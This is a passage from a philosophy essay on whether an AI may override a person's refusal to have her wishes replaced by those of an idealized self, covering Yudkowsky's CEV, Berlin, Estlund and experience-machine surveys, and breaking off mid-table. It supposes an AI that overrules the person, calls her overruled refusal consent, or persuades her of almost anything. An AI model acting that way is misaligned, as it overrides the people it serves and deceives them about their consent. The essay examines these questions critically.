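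Rosati's other objection is that the idea of the adviser may not make sense. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to other people takes a certain sort of person, and fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness takes a different sort. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one to the other.

There are decent replies to Rosati's arguments. Norlin thinks she shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that such an adviser is impossible, and he treats whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes as an empirical question. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. Rosati might accept an adviser who knew only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*,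 answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among that person's motives, which resembles Yudkowsky's "more the people we wished we were".

*Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's argument requires an idealized self who never makes mistakes. If we drop that requirement, rough comparisons may be good enough. One reader imagines Alice spending her only day of life reading a good book and Bob spending his being beaten up by baboons, and has no trouble saying whose life is better. Another replies that solving an easy case doesn't show that we can solve them all. That is true, but Ruth's AI might need to handle only the easy ones.

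Sobel later gave one of the best replies. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he says that the point of informing the idealized self is to give her a more accurate idea of what each option is like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it if she tried it. An expert testing which ice cream you like best would cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order. We can see that these steps improve the test without knowing the right answer in advance.

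Norlin's review also uses ice cream, and the two examples together show the reply's limits. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a sympathetic life and an obtuse one does change what you can appreciate afterwards. Sobel's test is reliable when trying the options leaves the person much the same. That is likely if Ruth is choosing a pension, but if she is choosing between the village and thirty years somewhere else, the woman who could report on those years is a different judge. Nebel has a similar worry about comparing his own life as a philosopher with that of a great basketball player, a life that would need ambitions he doesn't have. He is inclined to think that his present attitudes can legitimately affect which life is better for him.

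Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers an extreme version of this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been sympathetic to the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. But a version of him with full information would be more like a god than like him. He imagines it as "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warily says it is a bit like happiness, though it isn't conscious. He insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

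Carlsmith can't find any fact that would settle whether galaxy Joe, his idealized self, has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. He also asks whether you should consult a former dog with a vastly enhanced mind when deciding whether to put down your dog. That seems strange, and it is hard to say why the human case should be so different.

Carlsmith grants that even if his possible idealized selves disagree with each other, few if any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, and that where they agree, they may deserve more trust than he does in his present ignorance. One reader of his essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next, and Carlsmith finds this reasonable. But the reader adds that the method stops being useful after the most obvious corrections, and that even the simplest step involves a value judgement.

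Shemmer reaches a similar limit from Railton's definition. An informed self can't reasonably want me to want something unless I could acquire that desire rationally, so its wishes for me can't go beyond what it could reliably convey to me. This would keep Railton's adviser fairly close to the actual person, at what Yudkowsky would call short or medium distance. The objection that the idealized self is a stranger is therefore much weaker against a Ruth who has read up on pensions than against a galaxy-sized one.

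### People who speak for your real self

Even if the idealized Ruth is close enough to Ruth to speak for her, somebody still has to report what she says, and Isaiah Berlin worried about the people who do the reporting. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he described how the attractive idea of being one's own master can go wrong. People divide the self into a rational higher part and an impulsive lower part, and then somebody identifies the higher part with something larger, such as a nation, a class or a state. Rulers who accept this picture can ignore what people say they want and bully them in the name of their real selves.

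Berlin allowed that we may sometimes coerce people for their own good, but he objected to the claim that they aren't being coerced at all because their real selves have agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

If an AI overrules Ruth and says that she will be better off, she can reply that she won't, or that it is none of the AI's business. If it says instead that she *really* wants this, it can treat her protests as evidence about her lower self, and nothing she says can count against that claim. The honesty requirement in *Position* would presumably forbid an AI from describing an overruled refusal as consent.

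Yudkowsky saw the same danger, and his rule that a friend's informed disagreement settles the matter comes from a section on the "moral hazard" of his own idea. He gave two reasons for the rule. People readily meddle, and they are too unreliable at working out what others would want. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He acknowledged that society recognizes exceptions, such as parents and children, but called these exceptions dangerous.

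Both reasons concern human failings, which helps explain why he exempted AI from the rule. A well-built AI might extrapolate far more accurately than a friend and have no inherited urge to interfere. He also exempted AI because he thought that a genie granting Fred's deadly wish on demand would be doing little different from murdering him with a bullet.

Whether a particular AI is that accurate is a factual question that somebody has to answer. Yudkowsky's own safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The programmers might be able to see this, but Ruth would have to take their word for it, so by that rule it seems she should wait.

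An AI with no urge to run Ruth's life is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people build, own and instruct these systems, and Berlin's warning was about people. Such an AI could still serve a company or a government that wants to run her life. Yudkowsky tried to rule this out by forbidding the programmers to steer the system once it is running, though they could still switch it off or refuse to start it. That protects Ruth only if her AI is built that way and she can find out that it is.

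In the genie example, Fred demands that the genie do something that kills him, whereas Ruth asks the AI *not* to do something, which it can respect without granting any wish. The critic can fairly answer that standing by can also be terrible, if a powerful AI sees a disaster coming and keeps out of it because Ruth once said no. That is a good argument for an exception in emergencies, and Yudkowsky himself described CEV as "emergency first aid" for humanity and expected people to grow into voting on things directly. But an exception for emergencies doesn't justify managing Ruth's house and savings for the rest of her life.

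The critic might also say that Ruth is to a superintelligent AI as a child is to a parent. The gap in knowledge could well be that large. But parents have authority partly because their children will grow up and take over their own decisions, and that part of the justification is missing from an arrangement in which Ruth never gets to decide.

So Yudkowsky's reason shows that an AI that had proved itself could be exempt from the rule for friends, but not that Ruth should believe hers has proved itself. A good record can and should overcome this kind of distrust.

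### Refusing because she can't check

Ruth can refuse on the grounds that she has no way to check the AI's extrapolation, and that she doesn't let anyone act on conclusions about her that she can't check. She can hold this policy without guessing what the AI would conclude, and without believing that the village is especially valuable, that her idealized self is a stranger, or that anybody is untrustworthy.

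She does need some idea of the stakes. Suppose a correct extrapolation would improve her life by G, a wrong one would cost her L, and the AI is right with probability p. Accepting is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be greater than

L ÷ (G + L).

If a mistake would hurt her about as much as a success would help her, the AI needs to be right only half the time. If a mistake would hurt her twenty times as much, say because she can't get back the house and friends she gave up, the AI must be right more than 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that her policy depends as much on whether she could undo a mistake as on how often the AI makes one.

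Nebel lists uncertainty among the ordinary, respectable reasons for keeping things as they are. He has only owned Apple computers, and though another kind might be better in some ways and worse in others, he is satisfied and prefers the safe option. He also always cycles to a given place by the same route, because working out a better one isn't worth the effort. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay in reply to Bostrom and Ord, goes further and treats unease about change as a useful caution that evolution has built into us. On this view, people who can't say why they resist a change aren't necessarily mistaken, since the benefits of an arrangement may become clear only after someone disrupts it. The essay offers no data for this and leaves open whether instincts that evolved in a very different environment still serve us well. Nebel's computer example supports Ruth better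 because it doesn't depend on a theory of evolution.

The critic can reply that Ruth could accept whatever she can check or undo, as Fred can check a claim about the diamond by opening the box, and refuse the rest. This does seem better than refusing everything.

Yudkowsky thinks that the more distant our future selves are from us, the less weight we should give their wishes, and that their instructions should lose weight faster than their warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Ruth could draw the same line with her idealized self, listening to its warnings but turning down its plans. Yudkowsky also wanted a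 young AI that found people's wishes too chaotic to predict to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down, and never to guess. If the AI should be this cautious, it would be odd to call the same caution a bias in Ruth.

She may have good reason to refuse without hearing the AI's case each time, because a very capable AI might be able to persuade her of almost anything. If it could convince her of a bad plan nearly as easily as a good one, her being convinced is almost no evidence that the plan is good. Carlsmith considers a similar test, which treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him has good reason to decide beforehand whether to read it, and not to rely on the opinion he would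 have afterwards, because by then he would think the book had opened his eyes.

Carlsmith notices a problem with the test, however. People grow attached to their home towns and families whatever those are like. If Ruth had been born in another village, she would presumably have loved that one, so if she uses the test against the AI's arguments, her love of the village fails it too. She can answer with Cohen's principle, which rests on what the village is worth now and not on how she came to love it, but then she is no longer relying on caution alone. A policy of never hearing powerful arguments would also have kept many people from the books that did them the most good.

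Such a policy resembles the right to refuse transformative experiences that Silver defends, but a person can have a right and exercise it foolishly. Whether Ruth's policy is wise depends on p, G and L.

### If Ruth were fully informed

Suppose Ruth learned every relevant fact she could take in, including how the AI works, who controls it, how often it is right, and what her idealized self would choose.

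Her attachment to the village could easily survive this. She might learn that the village is dying or that her neighbours dislike her, and then she would have less to preserve. But if she learned only that she could be just as happy somewhere else, she could still want to stay, just as Job could still grieve for his first children after he had new ones.

The objection that her idealized self is a stranger would still apply too, and it might get stronger, because she would now know exactly how different that self is from her. It would stop applying only if she learned so much that she became that self. Even then, Carlsmith would say that the actual Ruth isn't bound by the result. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would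 become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

Distrust would depend on the AI's record, since a clean one would remove most of the distrust and a bad one would confirm it. Berlin's complaint would remain either way, because even an AI that is always right about Ruth's interests would be wrong to say that she had agreed.

An idealized Ruth would drop her policy of refusal, since she could check the AI's work. But this doesn't show that the policy was a mistake. Someone who won't cross a frozen lake because she doesn't know how thick the ice is would cross if she knew it was thick, and she is still right to stay on the shore until she knows. The critic's argument gives less weight to wishes that a person would lose if her faults were corrected. Ruth's inability to check the AI's work isn't one of her faults, and caution is a sensible response to it. If the AI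 knows its work is sound, it can give her a way to check it.

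## The case that idealized selves cannot judge the refusal

So far the idealized Ruth has served only as evidence about whether the actual Ruth is making a mistake. One could go further and let the idealized Ruth decide the matter. On this rule, a refusal of idealization does not count if the person's idealized self would withdraw it.

The rule is much stronger than the critic's original conclusion, which was only that Ruth's refusal deserves less weight than she gives it. The rule is still tempting, because it seems perverse for the AI to hold Ruth to a refusal she would take back if she knew more and thought better.

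### Ruling on one's own authority

The trouble shows up when the critic applies the rule one step at a time.

1. Ruth says that her idealized self's wishes shouldn't override her own.
2. The critic wonders whether to respect this, and turns to the rule.
3. The AI works out what the idealized Ruth would want, and finds that she would withdraw the refusal.
4. The critic concludes that the refusal counts for nothing.

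The last step works only if the idealized Ruth's wishes override the actual Ruth's, and Ruth denied that at the start. Suppose her brother tries to sell her boat and claims that she gave him authority over her property. She says she didn't. He then produces a letter confirming his authority, which he has signed on her behalf. He may have the authority, but the letter can't show it, because the letter is valid only if he already has it.

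In the same way, the circularity doesn't prove that Ruth's refusal is sound. It may well be a bias, but the critic needs some other reason for thinking so.

The rule causes no such trouble when Fred asks for box A. Fred is wrong about where the diamond is, but he doesn't object to anyone consulting a Fred who knows. In an example on Arbital, two honest scientists believe in very different figures for the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI to adopt the other's figure or a compromise. But they can agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence by the rules of probability, because they accept that method even though they expect different results from it. Ruth and the critic can't do this, because they disagree about the method.

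How soon the AI wrongs Ruth depends on what she is refusing. If she doesn't want anyone to model her mind, the AI ignores her refusal at step 3, whatever the idealized Ruth turns out to want. If she objects only to the AI acting on the verdict, step 3 is harmless, and she might be curious to hear the result.

The circle also arises in only one of the four possible combinations.

| | The idealized Ruth accepts | The idealized Ruth refuses |
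|---|---|---|
| The actual Ruth accepts | Nobody objects | The idealized Ruth gives up an authority that the actual Ruth offered her |
| The actual Ruth refuses | The circle | Nobody wants idealization |

If both the actual and the idealized Ruth accept idealization, the idealized Ruth is still approving of herself, but nobody disputes her right to do so. The actual Ruth may have accepted for a bad reason, such as being dazzled by the technology, but that is a different problem. If both refuse, everyone agrees that the AI should leave her alone.

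If the actual Ruth accepts idealization and the idealized Ruth refuses it, the AI would follow the idealized Ruth's wishes by ceasing to follow them. This is no more contradictory than a queen using her authority to abdicate. The actual Ruth gave the authority freely, so the idealized Ruth can give it back. The difficulty arises when the idealized Ruth withdraws a refusal that the actual Ruth still holds.

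### Informed Ruth and Willing Ruth

The rule also assumes that there is one idealized Ruth to ask. Suppose there are two idealization procedures. One gives Ruth all the relevant facts and changes nothing else, producing Informed Ruth. The other gives her the same facts and also removes her reluctance to change, producing Willing Ruth.

Informed Ruth knows that the AI would manage her savings better than she does, but she still refuses because she wants to go on managing them. Willing Ruth knows the same facts and consents, with no conflicting desire.

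Each of them approves of the procedure that produced her. Informed Ruth thinks that facts are what a person needs in order to judge well, and she regards Willing Ruth as somebody whose character the designers have tampered with. Willing Ruth thinks that reluctance clouds people's judgement, so to her Informed Ruth is only half improved. Both procedures therefore have self-endorsement, which means that the resulting self approves of being the one consulted. If the critic says that we should trust Willing Ruth because she endorses the way she came about, Ruth's defenders can say the same of Informed Ruth. (People whom a change has really altered often approve of it too, which raises a similar doubt, but they at least exist and can describe what happened to them.)

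Another weakness of Willing Ruth's answer is that the designers settled it when they put reluctance to change on the list of things to remove. They could have predicted her consent without running the procedure or knowing whether the AI's offer was any good. A designer who wanted the opposite answer could just as easily strengthen Ruth's reluctance and get a Ruth who refuses and is proud of it.

LessWrong's account of extrapolated volition as a moral theory handles cases like this by making what is right for you depend on extrapolating your mind as it actually is. If someone gave you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right for you. You would want to do something other than what is right. So the critic has to show that removing Ruth's reluctance is unlike the pill and more like turning down Fred's hatred of Steve.

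The theory distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change our minds by using conditions we would endorse for that purpose. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open who "we" are in Ruth's case. If the actual Ruth sets the conditions, she can decline to endorse the removal of her reluctance, and Willing Ruth then no longer counts as an idealized version of her. If an idealized Ruth sets them, somebody has to choose which idealized Ruth.

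Yudkowsky's formula has the same gap. He wanted each volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it asks what his volition is. Elsewhere he makes it fairly clear that the extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self", not from the volition it is meant to reach. You can't ask how you would define "flongy", a word he made up, if you were flongier. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser self to improve the definition, and so on, while keeping track of the growing distance.

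This favours Informed Ruth. Her procedure gives the actual Ruth more facts, whereas Willing Ruth could come about legitimately only if Ruth wished to be less reluctant, either now or after learning more. In the example, neither Ruth nor Informed Ruth wishes this. But the argument still depends on someone's decision that idealization should begin with facts.

Arbital's discussion of CEV contains a step that roughly amounts to removing the attitude that stands in the way. The step deals with the fear that most people might turn out to be selfish at heart. The AI would first extrapolate everybody, then extrapolate only the people who had contributed to the project and let them approve or reject the outcome. If any extrapolated person worried about this check, the AI would delete the worry and extrapolate them as though they didn't have it.

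Removing people's worries about the check has a respectable purpose, since the prospect of the check might otherwise change what they turn out to want. But the step removes the worries of someone who thinks the check is unjust along with those of someone trying to get round it. The absence of complaints afterwards would therefore not be evidence that the check was fair.

### What a withdrawal is worth

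An idealized self's answer can still be useful. If Informed Ruth had withdrawn her refusal, that would have been some evidence that the refusal was biased. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the idealizing procedure leads people to withdraw biased refusals and how often it leads them to withdraw sound ones.

Take invented figures again. Suppose that Ruth's refusal is equally likely to be biased or sound. Suppose also that the facts-only procedure would lead her to withdraw it with probability 0.9 if it is biased and 0.3 if it is sound. If she does withdraw it, the probability that it was biased becomes

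(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

So a withdrawal makes bias three times as likely as soundness, which ought to give Ruth pause. Now suppose that the procedure which also removes her reluctance would lead her to withdraw a biased refusal with probability 0.95 and a sound one with probability 0.9. After a withdrawal, the probability of bias is

0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 0.51.

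The probability that Ruth had good reasons to refuse started at 0.50, and Willing Ruth's consent barely changes it, because she consents nearly every time whether or not Ruth did.

In the example, Informed Ruth kept the refusal. She would do that with probability 0.1 if the refusal were biased and 0.7 if it were sound, so the probability of bias falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If we treat the two women's answers as independent evidence, Willing Ruth's consent then raises it to about 0.13.

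Adopting the rule amounts to assuming that an idealized self would never withdraw a sound refusal. The chance of such a withdrawal drops from 0.3 to zero, so any withdrawal, from any procedure, proves bias with certainty. But sound refusals can disappear too, as with the person at the frozen lake. If Ruth refuses because she can't check the AI's work, even the facts-only procedure might give a 0.9 chance of withdrawal whether her refusal is biased or sound, and then a withdrawal is no evidence of bias.

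The critic could avoid this by defining a biased refusal as one that the idealized self would withdraw. The calculation would then be trivial, and "biased" would no longer mean that anything was wrong with Ruth's thinking. To estimate the real probabilities, we would need cases where we can tell whether the refusal was sound without relying on the idealized self's verdict, so practical tests of a refusal matter.

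### Standards that pass their own test

Political philosophers have faced the same problem with groups of people. John Rawls held that a principle can help justify political power only if all reasonable citizens could accept it, and that it need not be true to do so. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, points out that Rawls's requirement is itself a principle of this kind, so all reasonable citizens must be able to accept it too.

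Estlund illustrates this by replacing reasonable citizens with other groups. Suppose no principle is admissible unless all redheads can accept it. Many redheads would find this standard as absurd as everyone else does, so it fails its own test. A standard can pass its own test only if every member of the chosen group agrees that they, and nobody else, should have a veto. Estlund calls such a group insular.

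However, there could be any number of insular groups. Estlund supposes for the sake of argument that the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, are one, since each member might think the sect's members are exactly the right people to hold the veto. Their standard would then pass its own test as well as Rawls's does. Estlund says that a group's acceptance of itself "is no answer at all" to the question of why it should hold the veto and not another group.

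Failing the test doesn't refute a view either. Estlund's example is the doctrine that judges should interpret the US Constitution only by doctrines found in the original document. The document apparently doesn't contain that doctrine. If the framers had written it in, it would have passed its own test without being any wiser.

Yudkowsky accepts a failure of this sort in his own proposal, CEV. He refused to build in a list of inalienable rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He would instead let extrapolated humanity vote on them, though he expected the majority to say afterwards that he should never have put them to a vote. CEV would not endorse itself in that respect, but he still thought it was the right thing to do.

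Estlund's argument applies fairly directly to idealized selves, because he allows that "reasonable people" might mean hypothetical people who are always reasonable. The facts-only procedure would produce one set of selves, and a procedure that also removes reluctance would produce another. If each set recognizes only its own members as competent judges, both are insular, and Informed Ruth and Willing Ruth could reject each other as judges indefinitely.

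His solution is to assert one claim as true, not merely as acceptable to the people it empowers. He thinks a political theory can leave the truth of its other principles open but needs "a single point of contact with the moral truth". The critic's claim might be that reluctance to change distorts people's judgement about their own lives. The critic would have to argue for that without citing Willing Ruth, perhaps by showing that reluctant people make choices that go badly by their own standards.

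Estlund admits that this may look like no progress, because the Branch Davidians can also say that their standard is the true one. He replies that the two claims aren't equally good, since at most one of them is right. But he adds that requiring the standard to be true doesn't empower anyone to decide for others what the truth is. An AI that announced that Ruth's reluctance was a fault would still have to give reasons, and she could still dispute them.

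### The exit that Ruth can't use

Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that people would reject the whole arrangement. He complained that others who proposed moral principles for an AI never included an emergency exit in case the principles were wrong, and he intended CEV to have one built in. If extrapolated humanity doesn't want anyone to act on its extrapolated volition, the system replaces itself with something else we want or shuts down in an orderly way. This required no special clause, because an AI that does what extrapolated humanity wants will stop if extrapolated humanity wants it to stop.

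But in the table above, the exit opens only if the idealized self refuses, whether or not the actual person does. If the actual Ruth refuses and the idealized Ruth accepts, the exit stays shut, even though this is the only case in which she needs it. Even if the idealized Ruth also refused, she would be only one person among billions.

Yudkowsky says that a person's immediate decision counts for something in the extrapolation. But if her future self would predictably shriek in horror at the decision, the future self may override it. So the actual Ruth's refusal is one consideration, and the extrapolation determines how much it counts. The same thing happens if people don't want a machine to predict them. Yudkowsky thought that CEV would then fail harmlessly, but the AI would find out about the objection by predicting them.

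Until the final launch, actual people could stop it, either the programmers or a Last Judge. In Arbital's version, one volunteer would look at the outcome and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that nothing but the answer gets out. This person wouldn't be a product of the extrapolation, so the judgment wouldn't be circular.

Using a volunteer brings that person's own faults back into the judgment. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks who inspect the result of their own CEV and recoil because it contains no glorious deaths in combat. Using a volunteer also wouldn't help Ruth much, since the volunteer would presumably be someone else.

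A more basic difficulty is where the selves who could use the exit come from. Yudkowsky wrote, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Before an AI can work out what humanity wants, the programmers have to give it a definition of wanting that is good enough to answer very hard questions. The extrapolated people can then replace that definition with a better one. He thought different starting definitions might all lead to much the same end, or might lead to different ends, each self-consistent and the best by its own criterion. In the latter case his attitude was "okay. Whatever", as long as we end up somewhere nice to live.

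Informed Ruth and Willing Ruth are a small example of two such ends. Yudkowsky's lack of concern is understandable, since he thought the likely alternative was everyone's death. He also remarked that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might affect humanity's destiny as much as their choices do. But a designer who lists reluctance as a fault, unlike the bird, has a view on whether Ruth should refuse, and that view can determine whether any extrapolated Ruth would ever want the exit.

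### Circles that can fail

One reply is that everyone has to rely on themselves somewhere. We check our reasoning by reasoning and our memories against other memories. Many philosophers think ethics works similarly. In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls and Nelson Goodman, you adjust your principles and your judgements about particular cases until they fit together, with no outside check on the result. LessWrong lists it among the closest academic precursors of extrapolated volition. If this is good enough for the rest of ethics, it is hard to see why Ruth should demand more.

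The reply is right that circularity alone doesn't discredit a procedure. But checking one memory against another can reveal a mistake, as when you remember leaving your keys on the boat and then remember unlocking the front door with them. In reflective equilibrium, too, you can revise either a principle or a judgement, and you may have to drop a principle that leads to an appalling verdict. Ruth's refusal is one of the judgements that an idealization procedure has to fit, so it could be a reason to change the procedure. The rule prevents this, because the idealized self's withdrawal cancels the refusal.

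The value of the check depends on whether it could have gone the other way. Informed Ruth might have disowned her procedure, for instance if learning everything had overwhelmed her so much that she no longer trusted her judgement. Willing Ruth could hardly disown hers, because the designers removed the reluctance that was most likely to make her doubt the change. Her self-endorsement is therefore very weak evidence, though Informed Ruth's has some value.

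### Whether the actual Ruth is any better placed

A stronger reply is that the actual Ruth also argues in a circle. When she insists that her refusal counts, she relies on her authority to decide such things, which the critic disputes. If the idealized Ruth can't establish her own authority, it seems the actual Ruth can't either.

This is correct, so the circularity objection can't establish by itself that the actual Ruth should win. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, offers her a further reason. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friends and an interesting life, and cares above all about protecting the environment. Fully informed versions of Greenie might include a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York, a green-technology banker in Brussels and a violent eco-terrorist. Some of these selves would find each other repulsive, and Horne argues that none of them has priority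 over the rest.

Horne looks for a way to break the tie between Greenie's idealized selves. She could follow the one most like her, but Horne thinks that all of them are equally Greenie, and that people idealize because their present selves make mistakes. Or the idealized selves could vote, but Greenie could hardly ever work out the result, and because the voters would have conflicting reasons, she might see no reason of her own to care about it. So Horne lets the actual Greenie choose which idealized self to trust, much as people elect a representative to use independent judgement on their behalf.

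The critic will ask why a badly informed and muddled person should have the final say. Horne answers that idealization has already corrected the misinformation and the muddle. Every candidate is fully informed and coherent, so Greenie makes no mistake by preferring one of them.

If this is right, and Informed Ruth and Willing Ruth are both genuine idealizations of Ruth, the actual Ruth may pick Informed Ruth, who refuses. Ruth then gets her way, but only because at least one idealized self agrees with her. Horne lets people choose among their idealized selves but not reject them all. He thinks very few people will find all of them alien, and that even those people are better off with a choice than without one. The Greenie who chooses is also aware of all her possible idealized selves, which no actual person is, so she has already been partly idealized before she chooses.

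Ruth also answers that she and the critic are asking for different things. She doesn't want to run anyone else's life based on her own verdict, whereas the AI would run hers based on the idealized Ruth's. If neither verdict can establish its own authority, then nobody has shown that the AI may override her, which is enough for her case.

This assumes that whoever wants to take over a person's affairs has to justify doing so, and the critic can ask where the assumption comes from. Leaving Ruth alone has consequences too. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own plan when he wrote that the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision. If Estlund is right, Ruth can't defend the assumption just by saying she accepts it. She has to argue that it is a true moral claim. Most people would grant it for a competent adult deciding about her own house and savings. They would be less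 sure if her refusal put other people in danger, or if she were about to drink poisoned orange juice.

### Testimony against oneself

An idealized self can give useful evidence without having the authority to decide the question. Its evidence may be most believable when it argues against its own authority, because we tend to believe people more when what they say doesn't serve their interests. If Informed Ruth knows everything about the AI and still asks it not to act on her wishes, nobody can say that she is claiming power for herself.

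The invented figures support this. The odds shift by a factor of three towards bias if Informed Ruth withdraws the refusal, and by a factor of seven towards soundness if she keeps it. Even the procedure that removes reluctance could provide evidence that the refusal is sound. If Willing Ruth unexpectedly refused, the probability of bias would drop from a half to a third, whereas her consent would hardly change it.

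An ordinary witness can testify against her own interest, but an idealized self has no real interest to testify against, because she gains nothing from the AI's obedience. A designer could also make a version of Ruth so humble that she would disclaim authority over anything, and her refusal would then be as worthless as Willing Ruth's consent. So the testimony still has to come from a procedure that could have produced the other answer.

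If the idealized Ruth says she should not be in charge, the AI can believe her without putting her in charge, just as you can take a friend's word that she is the wrong person to look after your money. If the actual Ruth has also refused, the question is settled. If she has accepted, she should hear the warning before the AI acts on her behalf.

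## What the experience-machine experiments found

Philosophers have an imaginary case that resembles Ruth's, and researchers have put it to hundreds of people. You are offered a place in an experience machine, which would give you any experiences you like but cut you off from reality. Your life would feel much better than it does now, but you refuse. For decades, most philosophers who wrote about the case thought that people refuse because they value reality. More recently, several have argued that people refuse largely out of status quo bias. The two explanations predict different answers when the details of the story change, so researchers have varied the details and counted the answers.

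### Why refusal seemed to show that people value reality

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks you to suppose that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You could choose the experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and in the tank you would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick expected most people to decline to plug in.

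In 1989, Nozick changed the story so that you would plug in for the rest of your life. "Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" would offer the machines to everyone, so you wouldn't need to stay out to help other people. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi prefers this version because it offers a plain choice between two whole lives. When a researcher tested the 1974 version, 9% of the people who refused complained that coming out every two years would be depressing.

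Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism is true, you would be better off in the machine. Since most people wouldn't go in, philosophers concluded that people care about something besides how their lives feel, and reality was the obvious candidate. Buscicchi mentions a list of 28 scholars who thought the case refuted hedonism. *Thought experiment 8* (Edmonds 2025) still presents the old reading, introducing the machine to *New Statesman* readers as simulated pleasure that negates what it means to be human.

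It doesn't strictly follow from most people's refusal that reality is valuable. Most people also value wealth, and someone who doesn't isn't necessarily mistaken. Buscicchi thinks the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, on which reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable. That argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

### Waking up inside the machine

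In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed a reversed experience machine, in which you learn that you are already connected and choose whether to disconnect. The choice is still between a more pleasant life and a more real one, so people who refused Nozick's machine because they value reality should want to leave this one. If they refused because they dislike giving up the life they have, many of them should stay.

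Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tested this prediction in 2010. In his story, which Ross (2022) reproduces in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a stranger comes to your door and tells you that scientists have plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. He says a computer program has produced everything you have ever experienced, and even the long queue for concert tickets was there to make the concert more enjoyable. You can stay connected and have your memory of the conversation erased, or you can go back to your real life.

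De Brigard divided 72 students among three versions of the scenario, 24 to each. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that they were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. In the version that didn't describe their real life, 54% chose to return to it. That share was 13% in the version that described them as really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50% in the version that described them as really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

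The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students stayed even though someone who wanted pleasure would presumably leave, and so would someone who wanted reality. De Brigard concluded that people don't want to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is real. He then ran another version that said only that the life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far". This time 59% stayed, compared with 46% in the first version that left the outside life undescribed.

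Each group had only 24 students, so the percentages stand for 13, 3 and 12 people, and the results for the undescribed life and the one in Monaco differ by a single student. A result of 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true figure from roughly 30% to 70%. It still suggests that more than a few people would not leave for Monaco, which counts against the idea that reality is all that matters to people here.

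People often misreport the 13%, which is the share who would leave a pleasant simulated life for prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, compares Nozick's case with De Brigard's and says that the share choosing reality "dropped significantly to 13%", without mentioning the prison. Wanting to avoid prison doesn't show status quo bias, and Nozick had asked readers to set aside such extreme cases, including the question of whether the machine is better than a life of torture.

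The undescribed version makes a better comparison, but still not a good one, because De Brigard never gave any of his groups Nozick's original story. Comparing his 54% with another researcher's figure for Nozick's case means comparing different students' answers to different stories, since Nozick's machine offers something close to bliss and De Brigard's continues the ordinary life you already have.

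Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, tells a gentler version of Nozick's story. While you are away at a conference about the experience machine, someone informs you that you are in one, and you take a pill that shows you reality. It is slightly duller than your life in the machine, and nearly all your friends and family either don't exist or are in machines. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the man you know as Dad. Would you take another pill and go back to the machine? Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's when he presents both, though he gives no figures.

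He regards the comparison as an example of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. The EA Forum's reference page *Reversal test* suggests treating the two as distinct. Bostrom and Ord ask about the opposite change, such as making people less intelligent instead of more, whereas Kolber and Weijers keep the same pair of lives and change which one you already have. The distinction matters because your existing life includes other people, as Weijers's story shows.

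### One change at a time

Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports a later set of surveys that deals with several of these problems. On August 15, 2012, Weijers handed out forms in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each form contained one of seven scenarios, and no student answered more than one. Nozick's own story was among them, so this time there was a baseline. Of the 79 students who read it, 66 (84%) chose reality.

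Four of the scenarios form a sequence. Each differs from the one before in a way that should not matter if people are simply weighing reality against pleasure.

| Version | Who would be in the machine | Chose the machine | p-value for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's story | You | 16% | |
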